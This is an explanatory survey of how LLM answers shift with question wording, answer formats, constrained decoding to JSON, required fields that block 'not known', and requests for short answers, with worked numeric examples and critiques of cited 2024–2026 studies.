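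Yes-or-no questions have the same problem. A model may favour the word "yes", the first answer printed or agreement in general, and one question isn't enough to distinguish these preferences. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates them by putting each moral dilemma in many matched forms. The forms vary whether the question asks the model to approve or oppose an action, and whether "yes" or "no" comes first. Another set of forms replaces "yes" and "no" with the labels A and B, which separates a preference for the word "yes" from a preference for affirmative verdicts.

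*Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency* (Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues, 2026) changed the wording of yes-or-no questions instead. Many models became more likely to answer "yes" when the question included a phrase seeking agreement. The models were also especially prone to inconsistent answers when a word was replaced with its antonym. For example, a model contradicts itself if it answers "yes" to both "Is the bridge open?" and "Is the bridge closed?" Neither change is a strict paraphrase, since an antonym reverses the expected answer and an agreement-seeking phrase adds pressure to agree.

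### Questions without an answer key

Variation also matters for questions about values, although they have no answer key. If a model's answer supports legal euthanasia under one wording and opposes it under another, neither answer alone shows which view the model tends to express.

In 2024, Röttger and colleagues found that models' answers changed between paraphrases and between forced choices and open responses. However, *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) found that large models were fairly consistent across both. The models tested, such as Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4o, are out of date, but the reasons for the disagreement still matter to anyone designing a similar test.

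Moore and colleagues used GPT-4 to write more than 8,000 questions on over 300 topics, including paraphrases and translations. For multiple-choice questions, they recorded the probability that a model gave to each option. They then measured how far apart these probabilities were under different wordings, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two sets of probabilities $P$ and $Q$ with average $M$, this is

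$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k P_k \ln\frac{P_k}{M_k} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k Q_k \ln\frac{Q_k}{M_k}$$

It is zero when the two sets are identical. To compare several wordings at once, Moore and colleagues find a central set of probabilities, $C$, that is as close as possible to all of them, and average the distances from it:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sqrt{\mathrm{JS}(C,P_i)}$$

(Their printed formula has no square root. But they say that $D$ can reach about 0.46 with two possible answers and 0.56 with three, and those limits match the version with the square root and natural logarithms.)

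Here are some invented cases with two possible answers, "support" and "oppose":

| Probability of "support" under each wording | Divergence | Does the most probable answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.13 | No |
| 55% and 45% | 0.04 | Yes |
| 100% and 0% | 0.46 | Yes |
| 100% four times and 0% once | 0.27 | Yes, once |

The second row shows one way two teams studying the same model could disagree. A team that records only the chosen answer sees a complete reversal, while a team that measures divergence sees almost no change.

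Moore and colleagues also compared the models with people. On sets of related questions about one topic, the average divergence was 0.29 for 84 human participants, 0.19 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model and 0.12 for its base version. On paraphrases, large models were at least as consistent as a separate group of 81 people. But the comparison favours the models, because Moore and colleagues recorded people's answers as choices with a probability of 0 or 1. If a person leans slightly towards "yes" on one wording and slightly towards "no" on another, their answers have a divergence of 0.46, while a model with the same slight leanings has a divergence of 0.04.

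Consistency also varied by topic, with Llama 3 more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics as on controversial ones. Among controversial topics, its divergence was close to 0 on women's rights but about 0.4, near the maximum, on euthanasia. A model can therefore be consistent on average across many topics and still reverse its answers on a few.

Most models were somewhat less consistent in open-ended answers than with options. Consistency within a topic was 27% higher with options for Yi and 57% higher for Stability, but 20% lower for Llama 2. These comparisons depend on the stance labels that Llama 3, itself one of the models tested, assigned to the free-form answers. Its labels agreed substantially but not perfectly with those from Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, with a median Fleiss' kappa of 0.7. The labels also discard detail. An answer that supports euthanasia for any adult who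 asks and one that supports it only in the last weeks of life may both count as "supports".

Moore and colleagues suggest that model size explains much of the disagreement, because earlier researchers mostly found inconsistency in smaller models. They didn't test this properly, since their smaller models had trouble formatting answers and most also showed option-order bias.

### Yes, no or neither

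In *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) asked five models 200 opinion questions, each with five paraphrases, at a temperature of zero, and allowed only "Yes", "No" or "Neither" as answers. DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave their most common answer about 90% of the time, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B did so somewhat less often.

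Answers are less stable across wordings than that 90% suggests. If one answer in five differs from the other four on half of the questions, and all five agree on the rest, the model's score is 90%, but two randomly chosen wordings of the same question get the same answer only 80% of the time. If the differing answers are concentrated in fewer questions, agreement could be as high as 87%.

Alhetelah and Ahmad also used Cohen's kappa to compare answers to the original questions with answers to the paraphrases. Kappa was 0.665 for Claude, 0.642 for Gemini and 0.638 for DeepSeek, but only 0.312 for Llama 3 and 0.307 for GPT-3.5. They interpret the low values as greater sensitivity to wording.

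Another possibility is that GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 gave the same answer to nearly every question. If GPT-3.5's raw agreement was 90%, a kappa of 0.307 would imply that about 86% agreement was expected by chance, as would happen if a model gave the same answer to about 92% of the questions. This would also explain why Alhetelah and Ahmad found that GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 agreed on 92.9% of the prompts. Claude agreed with the other models on only 33% to 48%, perhaps because it chose "Neither" more often. Alhetelah and Ahmad don't report how often each model gave each answer, so both explanations are guesses.

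They conclude that robustness depends more on training and reasoning design than on size. This is hard to support with five models, four of which have undisclosed sizes. Some of the paraphrases also differ slightly in meaning. One group includes both "should college education be free for everyone?" and "Do you support the idea of publicly funded college education for all citizens?" Someone who favours public funding alongside modest fees could reasonably answer "no" to the first and "yes" to the second.

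How many paraphrases count as equivalent depends on how strict the check is. Moore and colleagues read 657 English paraphrases on controversial topics and removed only three. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reuses their human participants' responses, but its main score leaves out 19 of 108 question pairs. In the excluded pairs, one version covers more people or makes a stronger claim than the other, such as "everyone" instead of "citizens" or "necessary" instead of "should". The screening uses fixed rules instead of human ratings, so it may exclude some harmless changes. Still, it suggests that some people who changed their answers in the 2024 comparison were responding to a real change in the question.

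Small changes can also add up when a researcher combines many answers into one score. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (October 2026) tested a 62-item political questionnaire in English, Spanish and French, with a reworded version in each language. Across all the models, average responses to the original and reworded items correlated at 0.92 to 0.94. Yet in English, the rewording moved four models' positions on the economic scale by about 0.9 to 2.5 points.

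A high correlation doesn't rule out such a shift. If a new wording makes a model more favourable to every statement by the same small amount, the correlation stays at 1 while the total can change. The two versions' responses also came from separate runs, so *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* doesn't attribute the shifts to wording alone.

### Changing the wording and the format together

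To find out whether free-form answers vary more across paraphrases than multiple-choice answers do, an experimenter has to test the same questions in both formats and reword them in each. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) rewords the questions in three benchmarks and tests 23 models, but each benchmark has its own questions, so a difference between two benchmarks could come from the subject matter rather than the format.

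*Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) comes closer. It presents each question as multiple choice, true or false, fill in the blank and open response, with three paraphrases in each format. A model solves a question in a given format if it answers at least two of the three paraphrases correctly. The main measures are the share of questions a model solves in at least one format and the share it solves in all four.

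These measures show whether a model still answers correctly when the format changes, but they hide much of the effect of wording. A question counts as solved whether the model answers it correctly under two wordings or all three. Guessing also helps more in some formats than in others. A model that guesses independently each time solves 50% of the true-or-false questions but about 16% of those with four options.

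Experimenters could use the same design to answer the question about variance if they reported agreement between paraphrases separately for each format. They would also need to sample each wording several times to separate variance between wordings from variance within each wording, and they would need to account for guesses matching more often when there are fewer answer options. Such a comparison may not exist yet for 2026 models.

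The result would probably depend on which wrong options the experimenters chose. In the example of the bridge that opened in 1911, a paraphrase might raise the probability of 1911 from 20% to 32% and lower that of 1908 from 30% to 22%. A model answering freely with greedy decoding would switch from 1908 to 1911, and so would a model choosing from a list that includes both years. If the list were 1887, 1911, 1934 and 1952, the model would choose 1911 with either wording. The options would then seem to have removed the effect of wording, although the probabilities had shifted just as much.

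## Forced output formats and short answers

Software that fills a database needs a record such as {"year": 1911}, with the right field name and a numeric value, rather than a paragraph about a bridge. Developers can request this format in the prompt or enforce it token by token, which is called constrained decoding. Either method can change the content of the model's answer as well as its format.

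### How a grammar limits the next token

Constrained decoding relies on a grammar, a set of rules for which texts are well formed. Before each token, the software takes three steps:

1. It compares the text so far with the grammar and marks every token that could come next in a valid record.
2. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero.
3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again, and picks a token as usual.

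If the valid tokens have a total probability of $Z$, masking the others raises a valid token's probability from $p$ to $p/Z$. For example, a model that would usually begin with "The answer is..." might give the opening brace of a JSON record a probability of 1%. If the brace is the only valid token, masking raises that to 100%, and the model has to continue from an opening it would otherwise rarely produce.

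The mask checks whether a token can lead to a valid record, but not how likely the model is to finish one. Suppose a bridge opened in 1911 and the record needs a four-digit year. The model starts with "19" (probability 0.6) or "18" (0.4). After "18" it always writes "87", which makes the record valid. After "19" it writes "11" only 10% of the time. Otherwise it writes "10" and then "s", which gives only the decade and makes the record invalid.

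| Answer | No constraint | Masking | Only valid whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910s (true but imprecise) | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| 1910 (false) | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| 1911 (correct) | 6% | 6% | 13% |
| 1887 (false) | 40% | 40% | 87% |

Masking leaves the chance of starting with "19" at 60%. When the model reaches "1910", the grammar blocks the "s" that would complete "1910s", so the model gives a false year instead of the true decade.

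The last column shows what would happen if the software drew complete answers and kept only the valid ones. The chance of an answer starting with "19" would be 0.06/(0.06 + 0.40), or 13%. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, explain that sampling exactly from this distribution is generally intractable, so developers use approximations. Exact sampling would preserve the model's relative preferences among valid answers, but it wouldn't make those answers true. Here it would more than double the share of 1887, because the grammar has excluded the model's most likely answer.

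### Does JSON harm reasoning?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared five models' answers in ordinary prose with their answers in JSON and two similar formats. The structured formats generally lowered accuracy on three reasoning tasks: GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), tracking objects that people swap, and joining the last letters of several words. Stricter format requirements tended to lower accuracy more.

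At least one of the causes was the order of the fields, which has little to do with JSON itself. On the last-letter task, every reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode, which guarantees valid JSON, put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model had to answer before working anything out. On classification tasks, JSON mode was competitive and sometimes better, perhaps because it narrowed the possible answers, as a list of options does.

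Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, retested the three reasoning tasks with Llama 3.1 8B and a reasoning field ahead of the answer. They measured the model's accuracy alone and with each of four programs that enforce the format. With the programs, accuracy rose from 80.1% to 81.6–83.8% on GSM8K and from 50.7% to 51.2–54.0% on the last-letter task. On the swapping task, one program made no difference and the best added about 3 points.

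These gains are compatible with the earlier losses because Tam and colleagues measured the effect of switching from prose to JSON, while Geng and colleagues measured the effect of enforcing JSON. A model could lose ten points when it switches to JSON and regain three when the format is enforced.

### The prompt or the mask?

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, blamed the mask and proposed having the model write an unconstrained draft first, then enforcing the format with the draft in the prompt. The draft lets the model reason in prose. It also makes the tokens of the record more probable, so the mask has less to change.

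"Strict accuracy" counts an answer only if it is both correct and in valid form. On GSM8K, a 1-billion-parameter model's strict accuracy rose from 15.24% with ordinary constrained decoding to 39.04% with a draft, and a 14-billion-parameter model's rose from 86.43% to 95.15%.

To separate the prompt from the mask, they tested the same models on MATH500, a set of 500 harder maths problems. Asking for JSON without enforcing it cost at most 5.2 points, and enforcing it cost many more. However, the unenforced answers got credit even if they weren't valid JSON. Adding the strict scores from their main experiment changes the picture (all figures are percentages):

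| Model | Plain prompt | JSON requested, any form accepted | JSON requested, valid form required | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6 | 41.4 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.4 | 71.2 | 40.4 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.0 | 47.6 |

If the two experiments used similar prompts, many of the correct answers in the third column weren't in valid JSON. The models may have ignored the request for JSON and reasoned in prose. When answers must be valid JSON to count as correct, enforcing the format doesn't lower accuracy and sometimes raises it slightly.

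The drafts also suggest that some of the loss has little to do with reasoning. When a draft already had the right answer, the final record was correct only 73% to 84% of the time, although the second step mostly had to copy that answer. Mathematical notation may be part of the problem. Lee and colleagues found that a fixed scoring rule missed correct MATH-500 answers written in different markup, which made formats look more harmful than they were. They used a judge model instead.

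Lee and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the mask. They tested six open models on maths, science and logic puzzles in four formats. Requesting a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points. Enforcing it with the mask lowered accuracy by only another 1.6 points, from 57.3% to 55.7%, and raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. When the models answered in prose and then reformatted the answer in a second request, results significantly improved in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in two.

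Three newer commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or nothing when Lee and colleagues requested a format. But in *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) reported that Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% on 100 hard maths problems when it had to answer in JSON. Fan's prompt required separate fields for the known values, the approach, each step and its verification. Haiku often ran out of tokens before finishing, so the length limit caused a large part of the drop.

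Fan argues that formats hurt models with little "spare capacity". This is hard to test, because without JSON, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost the same accuracy as Haiku (89.3%), yet it lost no accuracy with JSON. If accuracy doesn't show which model has spare capacity, the explanation only restates the result unless there is another way to measure that capacity.

### Gains under matched prompts

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, kept the prompt and expected format the same and varied only whether the format was enforced. They tested ten open models with up to 27 billion parameters on arithmetic, last-letter and competition maths problems. Models generally scored at least as well when the format was enforced, and often much better.

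Most of the largest gains from enforcing a format came from making answers readable. Qwen3-8B scored 56.7% on GSM8K when the prompt asked for JSON, and 90.9% when software also enforced it. Without enforcement, the scoring software could read only 62.6% of the answers and counted the rest as wrong. The model was right on about 91% of the readable answers (56.7 divided by 62.6), about the same as with enforcement. Nguyen and colleagues defend this scoring because a reply that breaks the required format is useless to a program that expects that format. But the gain is little evidence that the model reasoned better.

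Some gains did come from changing the answers. In one last-letter problem, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, then wrote "oya". Under a rule that the answer must have four letters, it wrote "oyaa". Rules like this raised Llama 3 8B's score on the task from 53.6% to 71.0% when it reasoned in prose first. Such a rule requires the developer to know how long the answer should be, and it can't catch an answer with the right number of letters but the wrong ones.

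Where the model reasons still affects its score. The same model scored 2.0% when it had to reason inside enforced JSON. Nguyen and colleagues agree with Lee and colleagues that such gaps come mainly from the prompt and the layout it requests, not from the token mask that enforces the format.

They also offer a proof that masking can't make the correct answer less likely. Fix the prompt and the reasoning, let $Y^*$ be the correct answer, and let $Z_t$ be the total probability of the valid tokens at step $t$ on the way to it. If the grammar allows $Y^*$, then

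$$P_{\text{masked}}(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t} \geq P(Y^*)$$

because no $Z_t$ is above 1. The proof is sound, but it covers only the probability of the correct answer. In the bridge example, that probability stays at 6%, as the proof requires, while the probability of a false answer rises from 40% to 94%. An accuracy score would record no change.

### Valid records with false contents

That gap matters for hallucination because these experiments mostly measure accuracy on maths, logic and exam questions, not how often a model puts an invented fact in a record. A model may score lower on maths because it had less space to reason, which is weak evidence about whether it would make up a birthday.

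A valid format guarantees very little about an answer's content. Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a model is about to write "89,000" in a field that forbids commas. The format constraint blocks the comma, and the model might continue with "890000", a valid number that is ten times too large.

Lee and colleagues observed a different failure in GPT-5.4-nano. When they enforced XML, another format with labelled fields, its accuracy on maths problems fell by 59 points. The model had started to fill the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Such a placeholder isn't a hallucination, since it doesn't state a falsehood, but a validator that checks only the syntax would accept the record even though it contains no answer.

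Drafting first doesn't fix false content either. Reddy and colleagues found that a wrong draft led to a correct record only 0.2% to 3.3% of the time. Converting a draft into a record can also turn a guess into a hallucination. If the draft says "probably 1911" and the record has room only for a year, the next program receives "1911" with no sign that it was a guess.

### Fields that can't be left empty

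A required field without a "not known" value creates a more direct problem. Suppose a model asked for the bridge's opening year would answer "not known" 70% of the time, 1911 12% of the time, 1908 10% of the time and 1913 8% of the time. If the field accepts only a year, the mask removes "not known" and divides the other probabilities by 0.3:

| | "Not known" allowed | Year required |
|---|---|---|
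| Not known | 70% | 0% |
| 1911 (correct) | 12% | 40% |
| 1908 or 1913 (false) | 18% | 60% |
| Chance that two answers match | 52% | 34% |

Accuracy more than triples, so a test that gives no credit for abstaining would favour the required field. But the share of false answers also more than triples, and the answers vary more despite the stricter format. The rescaled probabilities are also misleading. A detector that reads them after masking would get 40% for 1911, although the model originally gave it 12%.

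The tests of enforcement also use forced output formats. For the 2026 competition problems, Nguyen and colleagues' validity rule accepted only whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model that had failed to solve a problem could still submit a number, but it had no valid way to report the failure. This does no harm in a maths test with right-or-wrong scoring, but it would be a poor rule for a hospital record.

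A developer can let the field accept null, JSON's marker for a missing value, or add a separate field for the reason a value is missing. The prompt should also explain when to use these options, since a model may guess even when the grammar allows an empty field. A model may also make the opposite error and omit a fact it could have recalled or found in the document. Suppose 30 of 100 documents don't give a founding year, and the model returns null for 24 of them and for 3 of the other 70. It then invents a founding year for 6 documents and omits the stated year for 3. If the field had required a year, the model would have had to invent all 30, unless it used a dummy value such as 0000.

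To find out how much of this comes from JSON and how much from not being allowed to abstain, an experimenter would need four conditions: prose and JSON, each with and without the option to answer "not known". Correct, false and missing values would need to be counted separately, because an accuracy score doesn't distinguish false values from missing ones.

### Formats and reworded instructions

Enforcing the output format can make scores vary much less when the instruction changes. Nguyen and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-2B nine combinations of task description and format instruction on GSM8K, asking it to reason in prose and finish with JSON. Without enforcement, accuracy averaged 47.1%, with a standard deviation of 28.4 points. With enforcement, it averaged 74.9%, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points.

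Again, most of this is explained by whether the software could read the answers. When the format was not enforced, it could read 63.1% of them, and the model was right on about 75% of those. Some instructions apparently produced far more unreadable answers than others. Maiti and Chowdhury's news-sorting test showed a similar pattern.

A more demanding format can also add variation. Tam and colleagues tested Claude 3 Haiku on GSM8K with variants of the task description and format request. When the prompt asked for JSON without naming the fields, accuracy was 86.99% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. When it specified the fields, accuracy fell to 23.44% and the standard deviation rose to 22.9 points. Parsing errors could explain much of this drop. Tam and colleagues found them in 60% of the model's JSON answers to GSM8K, though they argue that parsing failures don't explain the losses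 in general.

These variants all reword the instruction or the fields and leave the question unchanged. They show how scores change when a developer edits a prompt, but they can't show whether requiring a year field makes a model give the same false date across paraphrases of "When did the bridge open?"

### Asking for a short answer

Required output formats often shorten answers as a side effect. Lee and colleagues compared about 110,000 pairs of formatted and free-form answers, and the formatted answer was shorter in 71% of them. Correct answers most often became wrong where the length had changed most, in either direction. The effect was extreme when Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to reply through a function call, in which the model fills in the inputs to a program. The median reply shrank from 752 tokens to 328, and accuracy fell from 60% to 10%, because the model submitted its answer without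 visible reasoning.

Requiring a short answer can therefore cause errors when the model has to work out the answer in its visible output. This matters less for a model that reasons in a hidden scratchpad first, since asking for one word doesn't limit that reasoning. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, such reasoning recovered most of the accuracy lost to forced formats on maths and science questions, but results on logic puzzles were mixed.

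In Phare, a benchmark from the AI-testing company Giskard, models made more false statements on factual questions when asked for short answers. One plausible reason is that correcting a user takes more words than agreeing. For example, a good reply to someone who asks why Australia moved its capital from Sydney has to say that Sydney was never the national capital before explaining the move. A model told to answer in five words may write "To settle an interstate rivalry", which leaves the error uncorrected.

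For questions without a false premise, making fewer claims is an advantage. At the accuracy rates Zhao and colleagues measured for GPT-4o's biographies, and assuming ten facts per 100 words, a 100-word biography would contain about 0.5 false facts on average and a 500-word one nearly five. The longer biography would also contain about 45 true facts, compared with nine or ten in the shorter one.

So a short answer can be safer for a reader who wants a few facts about a person, but riskier for one whose question contains a mistake. A fair comparison of short and long answers needs at least three numbers: the share of answers with any false claim, the share of claims that are false, and the share of answers that give the user what they asked for. For example, a model that answers "1911" to every question about bridges makes only one claim per answer, but that claim can still be false.

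Shortening a finished answer may work better than writing a short one from the start. Reddy and colleagues asked for answers of at most 256 tokens on subjects such as law and medicine, either written directly or compressed from a longer draft. A judge model preferred the compressed version about 80% of the time on faithfulness, which its instructions described as avoiding invented facts. But the judge had no source document to check against, and it preferred the compressed version at almost the same rate on overall quality and coverage. The faithfulness result may therefore reflect a general preference for the compressed answers rather than fewer false claims in them.
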